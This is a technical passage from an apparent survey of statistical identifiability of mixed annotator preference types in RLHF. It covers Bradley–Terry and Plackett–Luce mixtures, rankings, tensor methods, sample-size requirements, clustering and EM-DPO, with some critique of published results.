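If different annotators answer different questions, each annotator doesn't need to answer more questions as the number of types grows. A developer can divide the pool of pairs into three parts and ask each annotator one randomly chosen question from each part. Each of the three batches in Kruskal's argument is then a chosen question and its answer. If each part has many questions, the lists are long enough for those of many types to be linearly independent.

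For K types, K − 1 pairs in each of the first two parts and one pair in the third are enough if the lists in each of the first two parts are linearly independent and the types all differ on the last pair. Ten types would need at least 19 pairs, but still only three answers per annotator. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) credits Allman and colleagues with the underlying general result that three samples from each group suffice when the types' distributions are linearly independent.

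*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* helps explain why a large pool of questions differs from a single repeated question. The possible answer distributions for one question lie on a line between "always the first" and "always the second", so at most two types can have linearly independent distributions. A large pool provides more dimensions, which allows more types to be linearly independent.

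In some plausible populations, the groups' lists of win probabilities still lie on a line. If there are two opposite camps and an indifferent group, the indifferent group's list is the average of the other two, however many pairs there are, so the result for three answers does not apply. By the theorem of Tahmasebi and colleagues, five different questions would identify this population, as long as r differs between the two items in each of them.

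Oh and Shah turn three-way information into an algorithm through *tensor decomposition*. (A tensor is a table with three or more dimensions.) Write Pₖ for the list of type k's average answers to all N pairs in the pool. The matrix M₂ contains the average product of the answers to each two questions, and the tensor M₃ contains the average product for each three:

M₂ = the sum of wₖ Pₖ ⊗ Pₖ, and M₃ = the sum of wₖ Pₖ ⊗ Pₖ ⊗ Pₖ,

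where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next.

The matrix M₂ determines the space that the lists Pₖ span, but not the lists themselves. It also gives a change of coordinates that makes the vectors √wₖ Pₖ perpendicular, with length 1. In the new coordinates, M₃ is a sum of K terms built from these vectors, with coefficients 1/√wₖ. Unlike a matrix, a three-way tensor of this form can come from only one set of perpendicular vectors. Finding that set gives the coefficients, which determine the shares, and undoing the change of coordinates gives each type's average answers. A second algorithm then converts these answers into strengths.

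Oh and Shah's guarantee has three conditions:

- C1: M₂ has rank K, which means that the lists Pₖ are linearly independent.
- C2: The pool contains enough pairs. The required number rises with the number of types, and it is larger if the types differ on only a few pairs or if their lists are nearly dependent.
- C3: The pairs connect all the responses, so that one can get from any response to any other through a chain of comparisons.

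The second condition arises because annotators in this design never answer the same question twice. The diagonal entries of M₂, which are average products of two answers to one question, are missing, and the algorithm has to infer them from the rest of the matrix. The condition is far from a practical threshold because it involves the sixth power of a quantity called incoherence, which is large when the differences between types are concentrated on few pairs. In an example with two equally common types, Oh and Shah bound incoherence by 15, and 15⁶ is more than 11 million.

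Oh and Shah say the result applies when the number of types is much smaller than n^(2/7), which is about 7 when n = 1,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that a theorem with such conditions does not establish generic identifiability.

C1 excludes opposite types, whose lists are P and −P, and any type that is indifferent in every comparison, whose list contains only zeros. This limitation comes from the algorithm, not the data. Kruskal's argument uses both the win and loss probabilities, and the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are linearly independent even though the average answers 0.8 and −0.8 are not.

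### When answers are not independent

Annotators may repeat an earlier answer because they remember it. Suppose everyone is undecided between two responses, but half of the annotators repeat their first answer whenever the question comes up again. If each annotator answers three times, the expected counts exactly match those from a population of two equal camps, one choosing the first response about 85% of the time and the other about 15%. A fourth answer would rule out two camps, since 28.1% of annotators would choose the first response every time, compared with 26.6% under the two-camp model. But no number of answers would rule out a population in which a quarter always prefer the first response, a quarter always prefer the second, and half choose at random each time, because annotators who repeat themselves give the same answers as people with fixed preferences.

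Asking different questions reduces this problem, because remembering an answer about one pair shouldn't affect the answer to an unrelated pair. If annotators kept disagreeing when a question was repeated, but their answers to different questions didn't covary, that would suggest memory. It wouldn't prove it, because people can have firm but unconnected tastes.

Comparisons taken from one ranking are also dependent when they share a response. Oh and Shah claim in a footnote that such comparisons are effectively independent as long as the pairs are distinct, but the pairs must have no response in common. If a, b and c are equally good, a comes first in a third of all rankings, whereas it would win two independent comparisons only a quarter of the time. The covariance between "a against b" and "a against c" is 1/3, even though there is only one type.

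*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to test whether answers are stable, such as repeating questions in a later session, changing the wording and randomising the order. It describes a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave almost random answers to some political questions when asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues think answers are likely to be more stable when two responses clearly differ in quality than when the question is about values.

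A long interval reduces the effect of memory but gives people time to change their minds. If two equal camps each choose their preferred response nine times in ten and nobody changes camp, the covariance between repeated answers is 0.64. If 20% of annotators switch camps between sessions, it falls to 0.38, and a developer would underestimate how divided people are at any one time. If memory raises the covariance at a short interval and drift lowers it at a long one, the two values give a range for the covariance without either effect.

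Drift doesn't always require more answers. Allman and colleagues consider hidden Markov models, in which people move between types at constant rates and each answer depends only on the current type. With yes-or-no answers, 2K − 1 consecutive answers identify almost all such models, the same number as without drift. However, the analyst has to fit a model that includes drift, and that model assumes that the shares of the types stay constant over time.

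Finally, there may be no distinct types. Suppose annotators' win probabilities on a pair are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each annotator judges the pair three times, a quarter of them will choose the first response 0 times, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. Two equally large types with win probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21 fit these counts perfectly. With five repeats, three types with win probabilities of 0.89, 0.50 and 0.11 fit perfectly. If the number of types found keeps growing as annotators answer more questions, that suggests a continuous spread.

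*Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes that identifiability may fail when the number of types is infinite, because N repeats determine only the averages of u, u², …, uᴺ, and many continuous distributions share any finite list of such averages. The covariance identity still holds because it requires no assumption about the number of types.

A compromise is to let probabilities vary within each type. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* does this for correlated judgments with a beta-binomial model, which draws each member's probability from a bell-shaped or U-shaped distribution. Each additional parameter requires another equation, so three repeats are no longer enough to identify two types.

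### Choosing a design

All the designs below require an annotator's answers to be independent given the annotator's type. All except those in the first two rows also require the number of types to be known in advance. The design in the second row needs one more repeat if that number is unknown.

| Design | Answers per annotator | What the data determine | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, asked twice | 2 | Lasting disagreement τ on that pair | None |
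| One pair, repeated | 2K − 1 | Win probabilities on that pair and shares of K types | Types all differ on the pair |
| Two of the three pairs among three responses | 2 | Rewards and shares of two types | Exact Bradley–Terry choices; types differ on all three pairs |
| The same different pairs for everyone | 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 | Almost all populations of K types | No full circle of comparisons within a batch |
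| The same different pairs for everyone | 2K − 1 | Every population of K types | Types all differ on each pair |
| One random pair from each part of a pool | 3 | Win probabilities and shares of K types | Linearly independent lists in two parts; types all differ in the third |
| Oh and Shah's algorithm | 3 or more | Rewards and shares of K types | C1, C2 and C3 |

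## Choices and rankings over three or more responses

A developer who can't tell which answers came from the same annotator can still learn more from each answer by showing three or more responses and asking for the best one or a ranking. When an annotator picks one response out of three, the developer learns that the same person prefers it to both of the others. This is enough to distinguish some populations with identical pairwise win rates.

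### From pairs to rankings

In terms of strengths, an annotator picks i over j in a Bradley–Terry comparison with probability xᵢ/(xᵢ + xⱼ). The *multinomial logit* model applies the same rule to a larger set of responses:

P(i is chosen) = xᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all the responses shown).

If an annotator gives a short answer a strength of 3 and a medium and a long answer a strength of 1 each, the annotator picks the short answer 75% of the time when it is paired with either of the others and 60% of the time when choosing from all three.

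The Plackett–Luce model produces a ranking by repeating this choice. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Zhao and colleagues compare this to drawing balls from a bag, where each remaining ball's chance of being drawn next is proportional to its strength. For the annotator above, the ranking "short, medium, long" has probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 0.3.

A mixture model draws the annotator's type once and generates the whole ranking from that type's strengths. Zhang and colleagues stress that, unlike a single comparison, a ranking of n responses contains n − 1 successive preferences from the same user. Comparisons within a ranking are dependent if they share a response, but Zhao and colleagues prove that comparisons with no response in common are independent given the type. One ranking of six responses therefore contains three comparisons that are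 independent given the type (response 1 against 2, 3 against 4, and 5 against 6), the number that the three-question design for two types requires.

### The middle response

Suppose half of the annotators give three responses the rewards 1, 0 and −1, and the other half give them −1, 0 and 1. These are opposite types in equal shares, so every pair ties, just as if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators choose among all three, each type picks the middle response with probability

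1 / (e + 1 + 1/e) = 0.245.

The middle response therefore gets 24.5% of the choices, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. It is nobody's favourite, but we can't tell this from the pairwise results because every pair is tied.

The same question separates the 60/40 population with opposite camps from the 20/80 population with an indifferent majority. With rewards of log 9, log 3 and 0, the medium answer gets 23.1% of the choices in the first population and 31.3% in the second. With 300 annotators, that gap is about three standard errors. The question also separates populations in Zhang and colleagues' example, where infinitely many populations have every win rate at 1/2. For t = 3, annotators choose response 3 over both others 37.1% of the time if they are split over whether responses 1 and 2 are both good or both bad, and 23.1% of the time if they are split over which of the two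 is good.

An approximation for small rewards shows why a third response helps. Write dᵢ for the reward of response i minus the average reward of the N responses shown, and v for the average of the squared d's. Then

P(i is chosen) ≈ (1/N) · (1 + dᵢ + (dᵢ² − v)/2).

Reversing an annotator's rewards changes the sign of dᵢ but not the squared term, so the squared term doesn't cancel between groups with opposite rewards. It is always zero with two responses, because their rewards are equally far from the average, but with three it can't be zero for every response unless the annotator is indifferent among them.

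However, the extra information can be slight. Pairwise comparisons could not distinguish a population that clicks at random 10% of the time from one in which 5% have the opposite reward. Choices among three responses can distinguish them, but with the same rewards as before, the medium answer gets 24.1% of choices in the first population and 23.1% in the second, a gap that takes about 7,000 choices to reach two standard errors. The populations in the first example of a shared win-rate matrix, one split 60/40 between equally strong camps and the other 50/50 between unequally strong ones, are even harder to distinguish. The short response gets 44.0% of choices in one and 44.9% in the other.

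### Pairs and triples from unlinked annotators

A choice among three responses has three possible outcomes, whose shares add up to 1, so each set of three gives two equations. The table compares the numbers of equations and unknowns for two types.

| Responses | Unknowns | From pairs | From choices among three | From full rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 23 |
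| 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 119 |

With choices among three, there are more equations than unknowns once there are at least four responses, whereas pairs need five. Zhang and colleagues prove that four responses are enough for two-type mixtures to be generically identifiable from choices among three alone. They use the same method of counting solutions as in their pairs-only theorem.

Earlier results combined pairwise comparisons with choices from three responses. For three responses, this combination contains the same information as full rankings, even if every answer comes from a different annotator. "Long, short, medium" is the only ranking in which the short response beats the medium one without coming first. Its share of the rankings is therefore the short response's win rate against the medium one, minus the share of annotators who choose short from all three. In the 60/40 population of short-lovers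 and long-lovers, this gives 0.65 − 0.44 = 0.21, as the Plackett–Luce formula does. The same kind of subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings.

With four responses, choices and rankings are no longer equivalent. In Oh and Shah's example, people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in one population and d to c in the other. The two populations have the same distribution of choices from every possible set of responses. Telling them apart requires data that link each person's two preferences, such as rankings of all four responses.

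According to *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020), Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins proved in 2018 that choices from pairs and triples identify every population of two types over three or more responses if the analyst knows that the types are equally common. The proof for pairs alone left out only the case of an even split.

The exceptions return when the shares are unequal. Suppose the analyst knows that the types make up two thirds and one third of the population, and that everyone is indifferent between two of the three responses. In one population, the larger type picks the remaining response, a, from all three 60% of the time and the smaller type 20%. In another, the larger type picks it 32% of the time and the smaller type 76%. In both populations, a gets 46.7% of the choices among three overall and wins 61.1% of its comparisons with each of the others.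 The data therefore can't distinguish a population where the majority likes a from one where the majority is nearly indifferent and the minority strongly prefers a.

If e is the strength of a when the strengths sum to 1, a type picks a from all three with probability e and from a pair with probability 2 − 2/(1 + e). Two populations therefore match if they have the same average of 1 + e and the same average of 1/(1 + e), and the numbers come from this condition. For fixed shares, the two equations lead to a quadratic, which can have two solutions. When the shares are equal, the second solution just swaps the types' names.

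Tang proves that such cases are rare. For any known shares, two populations can agree on the choices from every set only if their strengths satisfy a particular polynomial equation, which confines the strengths to a set of measure zero. The proof reduces the problem to finding common roots of fourth-degree equations in one unknown. Tang adds that the conclusion still holds if the shares are unknown, although three responses would then give five equations for five unknowns, with no extra equations.

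### Full rankings

When annotators rank all n responses, Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of K types is not strictly identifiable if

K ≥ (n + 1)/2.

The proof, like the one for pairs, uses populations in which only one response, a, stands out. The position of a is then the only information a ranking contains about the annotator. There are n positions, so matching two populations takes n − 1 equations, and one more makes the coefficients of the types add up to zero, for n equations in total. Two populations of K types have 2K coefficients, so if n is at most 2K − 1, there are more coefficients than equations and a nonzero solution must exist. An explicit formula again ensures that K coefficients are positive and K are negative.

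For two types and three responses, this formula gives the same coefficients as the one for pairs. The two populations in the earlier table of strengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 therefore also produce each full ranking with the same probability. In both, response a comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%.

Zhao and colleagues prove that rankings of four or more responses identify every population of two types, so opposite camps, indifferent crowds and exact ties no longer make the population ambiguous. If two different populations gave the same probabilities for rankings of four responses, there would be up to four distinct types whose ranking probabilities, multiplied by nonzero coefficients, summed to zero for each of the 24 rankings. When the strengths of the other responses are linear functions of the strength of a, this condition becomes a polynomial equation of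 degree three or less that the strength of a must satisfy in all four types. A cubic has at most three roots, so two of the four types must be the same, which contradicts the assumption that they are distinct. The other cases take more algebra but lead to the same contradiction. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that 2K responses are also enough for populations of K > 2 types.

For larger numbers of types, they prove only generic identifiability. With n ≥ 6 responses, rankings identify almost every population of up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! types.

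| Responses | Strict identifiability fails from | Almost all populations identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 types | 2 types |
| 8 | 5 types | 6 types |
| 10 | 6 types | 24 types |

With six responses, the second theorem, on generic identifiability, adds nothing to the result for two types, and neither theorem settles the case of three types. Its factorial bound grows quickly as the number of responses increases. With ten responses, strict identifiability fails for six or more types, but ambiguous populations remain exceptional for up to 24 types. The Irish election model has four types and five alternatives, which is too few alternatives for the generic theorem to apply, so these results don't show that its ambiguous cases are rare.

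The proof of generic identifiability divides the responses into three groups, two of size (n − 2)/2 and one of size two (for even n). An annotator's rankings within the groups are independent given the annotator's type, so they can serve as the three batches in Kruskal's theorem. With ten responses, the two larger groups each have four responses and 24 possible rankings, so up to 24 types can have linearly independent distributions over the rankings in each group.

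The published proof skips two steps. The first is determining how each type compares responses in different groups, which can't be determined from the rankings within groups. Adding 1 to one type's rewards for every response in the first group would leave all the probabilities in the proof unchanged. In *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models*, Zhao, Villamil and Xia (2018) solve this problem in a more general setting, and their method also works here. They divide the responses a second time, into groups that overlap the original ones, and match the types across the two divisions by their shares, which almost always differ between types.

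The second gap is that the proof uses a result that holds for almost all unrestricted probabilities. Plackett–Luce probabilities for three or more responses satisfy extra equations and so form a set of measure zero, which the result might not have covered. But the argument only needs the types' lists of ranking probabilities to be linearly independent for almost all choices of types. This holds because a fixed weighted sum of ranking probabilities is zero for every Plackett–Luce type only if all the weights are zero, which can be shown by induction on the number of responses. The theorem therefore appears to be sound.

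### Partial rankings

Annotators rarely want to rank ten answers. Zhao and Xia consider cheaper reports: the top few responses in order, a ranking of a small subset, or the best response in a small subset. Their threshold for failure, K ≥ (l₁ + l₂ + 1)/2, comes from the same count as before. When one response stands out, its place among the top l₁ and its position within subsets of up to l₂ give l₁ + l₂ equations, including the one for the sum of the coefficients. Two populations of two types have four coefficients, so l₁ + l₂ must be at least 4. (If there are no subsets, l₂ counts as 1.)

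| What annotators report | l₁ + l₂ | Every two-type population identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite of all, and comparisons of pairs | 3 | No |
| Rankings of three | 3 | No |
| Top three in order | 4 | Yes |
| Top two in order, and comparisons of pairs | 4 | Yes |
| Rankings of four | 4 | Yes |
| Best of two, of three and of four | 4 | Yes |

The last three designs remain manageable with many responses because they mix kinds of question or use small subsets. In the design with the top two and pairs, different annotators can answer the two kinds of question.

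The last row also bears on an open question in Tang's paper. Tang conjectures, on the basis of numerical experiments, that choices from all sets of up to four responses identify every two-type population with known shares. The theorem of Zhao and Xia for choices from two, three and four responses, published a year earlier, seems to prove this and to cover unknown shares as well. (Readers who compare the papers should know that Zhao and Xia's summary of the earlier bound for full rankings swaps the number of types with the number of responses.)

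### Other kinds of noise

The Plackett–Luce model is a *random utility model*, in which an annotator draws a noisy utility for each response and ranks the responses by these utilities. Thurstone's model, for example, uses normal noise. Zhao, Villamil and Xia prove that if the noise is symmetric, mixtures of K types are not strictly identifiable from full rankings of 2K − 1 or fewer responses, the same threshold as for Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce noise is not symmetric, so neither this theorem nor the one for Plackett–Luce implies the other. With symmetric noise, negating a type's rewards swaps the probabilities of each ranking and its reverse. The proof uses this to pair each type with its opposite, which nearly halves the number of equations that two populations must satisfy to produce the same distribution of rankings.

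They also prove generic identifiability for n ≥ 4K − 2 if the noise can take any value, which means six responses for two types and ten for three. This guarantee is much weaker than the factorial one for Plackett–Luce rankings, but it doesn't depend on a convenient formula for the noise. In their experiments, mixtures with normal noise fitted real rankings better than Plackett–Luce mixtures.

### One choice among three when features are known

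If rewards are linear in measurable features, a single choice among three responses can identify far more than two types. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics (Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, 2012) to annotators. The theorem allows any number of types or a continuous distribution of weights b, and under its conditions, the shares of annotators who choose each response determine the whole distribution.

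A short calculation shows what the third response adds. Suppose one response has the single feature z, and the other two both have the feature value 0. The share of annotators who choose the first is the average of e^(bz)/(e^(bz) + 2), which for small z is

1/3 + 2m₁z/9 + m₂z²/27 − m₃z³/81 − 5m₄z⁴/972 + …,

where m₁, m₂ and so on are again the moments of the weights. For pairs, all the even powers were missing, which allowed balanced camps to disappear. Here no power is missing. (The coefficients involve Eulerian polynomials evaluated at −2, and those polynomials have no rational roots other than −1.) An analyst who knows the curve near zero therefore knows every moment. With several features, the same calculation along each direction gives the moments of the whole weight vector.

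Applying this result to a real dataset requires several assumptions. One is that the moments grow slowly enough to determine the distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues note that normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition, as does any finite list of types. A lognormal distribution of weights does not meet it.

The features of all the responses must be able to take every value in some region around zero, which rules out yes-or-no features. Responses close to zero are also close to one another, so each choice provides little information. For example, with two equal camps whose weights are 1 and −1, the first response gets 34.2% of the choices at z = 0.5, compared with 33.3% if annotators were indifferent. That gap is two standard errors wide only after about 11,000 choices. Because the gap shrinks with z², halving z multiplies the number of choices needed by roughly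 16.

The weights must also be independent of the features. Chidambaram and colleagues note that this rules out any link between an annotator's type and the prompts or responses they see. The assumption would fail if annotators wrote their own prompts and people with different tastes asked about different subjects.

The logit rule may be the most doubtful premise. It requires the ratio between an annotator's chances of picking two responses to stay the same regardless of which other responses are offered. Tang mentions a long-standing criticism that the multinomial logit is too rigid in this respect. This matters for the calculation above, where two of the three responses have identical features. If an annotator treats those two as one option and picks between them at random, the first response is chosen as often as in a pairwise comparison, and the even powers vanish again. A good fit would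 not rule this out, because a mixture with enough logit types can approximate any random utility model, a result Tang attributes to McFadden and Train.

### The experiment with three options

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, P1, P2 and P3, where P1 and P2 are exact opposites. Each simulated annotator made one choice between two or three phrases drawn from a set of 990. The prompt was one of 50 paraphrases of an instruction to choose the option that best matched the annotator's personality.

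The researchers then trained copies of Mistral 7B, an open language model, with EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training one model per type on the comparisons, weighted by those estimates. They compared it with a simpler method that first clusters annotators by the text they chose. The table shows the reward margins, which measure how strongly training moved a model towards the phrases a personality prefers and away from the ones it rejects. As with the earlier accuracies, each personality's score comes from the model that suits it best.

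| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.228 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 0.116 | 0.134 | 0.585 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 0.152 | 0.423 | 0.729 |
| Clustering first, pairs | 0.222 | 0.223 | 0.546 |
| Clustering first, choices among three | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.688 |
| Types known | 0.977 | 1.226 | 0.696 |

Choices among three responses gave higher margins than pairs for every personality and with both methods, as the theory suggests. But the size of the improvement doesn't follow the theory closely. P1 and P2 are mirror images with equal shares, so a third option should help them about equally, yet EM-DPO gained 0.036 on P1 and 0.289 on P2. Even with three options, both stayed far below the result with known types.

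The accuracies are less favourable. With EM-DPO, choices among three raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on P1 and 3.4 on P2, but lowered it by 1.7 on P3. Among the methods that weren't given the types, the single model had the highest accuracy on P3 and clustering with three options had the highest margin on P1, so the reported results don't support Chidambaram and colleagues' claim that EM-DPO with three options performed best on both measures. They used 256 evaluation examples and report no error bars. If each accuracy comes from 256 examples, its standard error is about three percentage points, and none of the three differences would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

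A simpler possible explanation for any improvement is that each annotator supplies more information than in a pairwise comparison, because a choice among three shows that one phrase beat two others. An experiment could separate this effect from identifiability by giving the pairwise method many more annotators. If the theory is right, scores on P1 and P2 should stay near chance however many annotators there are. Chidambaram and colleagues don't report such a test. They did vary the number of groups and settled on four, although the simulated population had three personalities.

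### Is a third response necessary?

Even when two types are opposite, a pair of comparisons by the same annotator can reveal them in much the same way as one choice among three, so the phrase "the necessity of ternary preferences" in the title of their paper is too strong. Suppose the annotators with rewards 1, 0 and −1, or the reverse, each compare the middle response separately with each of the other two. If an annotator's two answers are independent given the type, the middle response wins both comparisons 19.7% of the time, compared with 25% for indifferent annotators.

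Chidambaram and colleagues also consider annotators who each make many comparisons. They prove that an annotator's win probabilities determine their weights if the compared pairs differ in as many independent directions as there are features. They argue that this is impractical because a realistic reward model has a great many features. But this requirement is for learning one particular annotator's weights, and learning how weights are distributed in the population takes much less.

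In fact, two comparisons per annotator are enough under the conditions of the theorem for three responses. Let both pairs have the same feature difference z, which can vary from one annotator to the next. The share of annotators who pick the first response both times gives the average of σ(b · z)². Together with the ordinary win rate, this determines the average of (σ(b · z) − 1/2)², which with a single feature is

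m₂z²/16 − m₄z⁴/96 + …

The series contains every even power from the second onwards, so it supplies the even moments, and the win rates supply the odd ones. Two answers from each annotator are therefore enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, however many features there are. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so that annotators don't repeat a remembered answer.

Zhao, Villamil and Xia's general identifiability proof for rankings uses only pairwise comparisons, not choices among three or more options. It splits each ranking into comparisons of separate pairs, such as 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and then splits it again into 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 1. Annotators who answered either set of pairwise questions directly would supply the same information, as long as the analyst knew which answers came from the same annotator.

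If each annotator answers only once, pairwise comparisons can't identify a population with opposite types or a broad spread of weights, but adding a third response to the comparison makes it identifiable. This would matter to a developer who collects votes from anonymous visitors and can't link votes from the same visitor. A developer with annotator identifiers can either show each annotator three responses together or ask about two separate pairs. Two pairs usually require reading four responses instead of three, but they don't require the logit rule to hold across sets of different sizes.

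## Estimating the types from finite data

A design that identifies the population from exact probabilities may still need more annotators than a developer can recruit, most likely when the types are similar. Suppose half of the annotators pick the first of two responses with probability 0.5 + ε and the other half with probability 0.5 − ε. The overall win rate is 0.5 for any ε, so the developer has to look at repeated answers from the same annotator.

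### A signal of ε²

With answers coded as 1 and 0, the covariance between an annotator's two answers is ε², so annotators repeat their first answer with probability 0.5 + 2ε² instead of 0.5. With N annotators, sampling noise shrinks only as 1/√N, so detecting the two types takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ annotators. The table shows how many annotators are needed for the signal to reach four standard errors. The last column shows how many annotators of one type, answering once each, would be needed to distinguish that type from coin-tossers equally clearly if the developer knew their type.

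| ε | Annotators who repeat their answer | Annotators needed, types hidden | Annotators needed, type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 10,000 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 50.5% | 160,000 | 1,600 |

Halving ε multiplies the required sample size by 16 when the types are hidden and by 4 when they are known. A better statistical method wouldn't help, because the only information in two answers from this population is whether they agree.

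More answers per annotator help. Ten answers contain 45 pairs, so at ε = 0.1 about 220 annotators would be enough. They would give 2,200 answers in total, compared with 20,000 from the annotators who answer twice. However, with a sample of only 220 people, the estimated share of each type would have a standard error of about three percentage points, even if the developer knew everyone's type.

Annotators' memory of their earlier answers also matters more when the signal is weak. If all annotators answer by coin toss, but 4% remember their first answer and repeat it, 52% will give the same answer twice, the same share as with two real types at ε = 0.1.

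### More types, and populations that almost match

Estimating the sizes of the types is harder than detecting that the types exist. In the population above at ε = 0.1, half the annotators have a win probability of 0.6 and half have 0.4. A population in which 20% of annotators have a win probability of 0.70 and 80% have 0.45 has the same win rate and the same rate of repeated answers. If everyone answers three times, 14.0% of the first population and 14.15% of the second choose the first response every time. Separating the populations by four standard errors takes about 110,000 annotators. If all the win probabilities were half as far from 0.5, it would take about 7 million.

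The same calculation extends to more types. When each annotator answers one question repeatedly, two populations of K types can have the same averages of u, u², …, u^(2K − 2), where u is an annotator's win probability. If all the win probabilities lie within about ε of one another, the averages of u^(2K − 1) then differ by order ε^(2K − 1). Telling the populations apart therefore takes on the order of 1/ε^(4K − 2) annotators. With three types, halving ε multiplies that number by 1,024.

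*Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) similarly proves lower bounds on sample size by constructing two distinct mixtures with matching moments. Its results are for the Mallows model, in which each type has one central ranking and its members report noisy copies of it. There seems to be no published lower bound of this kind for Bradley–Terry mixtures.

Populations close to the non-identifiable set are hard to estimate even when their types are very different. Suppose 60% of annotators have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −0.9. Exact win rates would identify this population. In a second population, 20.4% have a weight of 1.2 and everyone else is indifferent. For feature differences up to 4, the two populations' win rates differ by at most 0.06 percentage points. Even if the developer used only the most informative feature difference, this gap would reach two standard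 errors only after about 3 million comparisons. If each annotator answered twice at a feature difference of 2, a few dozen annotators would be enough to tell the populations apart.

### Knowing the types and knowing who belongs to them

If there are two equally common types, we can assign each annotator to a type by the majority of their answers to one repeated question. The table shows how often this assignment is wrong.

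| Answers per annotator | Win probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | Win probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% |

Recruiting more annotators improves the estimate of the population but leaves these error rates unchanged. With win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an annotator must give about 65 answers before the error rate falls to 5%.

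A developer who treats the assignments as correct will also get the types wrong. Suppose annotators with win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 each answer three times, and the developer calculates each group's win rate from the same answers used to sort the annotators. The estimates will be 0.84 and 0.16, however many annotators there are. Annotators who answered by tossing a coin would appear to be two types, with win rates of 0.75 and 0.25.

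Fresh answers from the same annotators reveal the mistake, because each group of annotators who answer by coin toss would then have a win rate of 0.5. For the real types, fresh answers give win rates of 0.74 and 0.26, which are closer together than the true rates because some annotators are in the wrong group.

### Clustering annotators

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, study annotators who each compare many pairs. Their algorithm has four steps:

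1. Draw two random subsets of the comparisons, one for sorting annotators and the other for estimating rewards.
2. For each annotator, count how often each response won, minus how often it lost. This turns a list of n(n − 1)/2 mostly empty entries into n numbers.
3. Reduce these lists to the K dimensions in which they vary most, and group annotators whose lists are close together.
4. Fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group.

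The second step removes a lot of noise while keeping different types far apart. When rewards are small, an annotator's expected comparison results are almost linear in them, so the net wins keep nearly all the information about the type. Even when rewards are so far apart that annotators never make mistakes, the expected results lie only about 35 degrees from the linear space that the net wins describe.

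The guarantee that at most a fraction 1/log N of each group is misplaced requires the types to be equally common and their rewards to come from independent uniform draws. If there are at least as many annotators as responses, each annotator must also make on the order of K² comparisons, times powers of logarithms.

The constants make the guarantee impractical. For two types, 1,000 responses and 1,000 annotators, the condition requires about 337,000 comparisons from each annotator (assuming natural logarithms), and it still allows up to 14% of each group to be misclassified. With 100 responses, there are too few pairs to satisfy the condition. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirement grows with K than for planning a study.

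Wu and colleagues also prove that the relative error in a group's estimated rewards is at most a constant times the larger of the usual sampling error and the share of annotators placed in the wrong group. This ensures good estimates when few annotators are misplaced. But if each annotator gives too few answers to be sorted reliably, the bound doesn't shrink to zero as more annotators join.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines assigning individuals to types with estimating the types. Its algorithm takes the number of types K and comparisons labelled by individual. It looks for the K reward functions that maximise the total log-likelihood when each individual is assigned to the type that best fits their answers. It then trains one policy for each type.

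This objective would fail if everyone made only one comparison. If the first type has any reward function that gives every response a different reward, and the second type has the opposite rewards, then one of the two types agrees with whatever an annotator answers. The fit gets closer to perfect as the rewards grow, up to the cap that Park and colleagues place on the size of the parameters, so the developer would find two strongly opposed types in any dataset.

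### Expectation–maximisation

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm avoids assigning anyone definitely. It starts from a guess at the mixing weights and each type's rewards, and then repeats two steps. The E-step calculates the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

γᵢₖ = wₖ · Pₖ(i's answers) / [w₁ · P₁(i's answers) + … + w_K · P_K(i's answers)],

where Pₖ(i's answers) is the product of the probabilities that type k gives to each answer. The M-step sets each mixing weight to the average of γᵢₖ over annotators. It then refits each type's rewards to all the comparisons, giving annotator i's comparisons the weight γᵢₖ.

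If two equally common types prefer the first response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, an annotator who chooses it twice and the second response once belongs to the first type with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. EM counts this annotator as 80% of a member of the first type and 20% of a member of the second, which avoids the exaggerated estimates that come from sorting annotators by their majority choice.

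Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO applies these steps to language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. EM-DPO trains K language models, one per type. The E-step uses their implied rewards to calculate γᵢₖ, and the M-step trains each model by DPO on the weighted comparisons.

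(Anyone who implements the method should check the E-step. The published algorithm leaves out β, which the derivation includes and the experiments set to 0.1. For a gap of 3 between two log-ratios, the win probability is 0.57 with β and 0.95 without it, so leaving it out would make the type assignments much too confident.)

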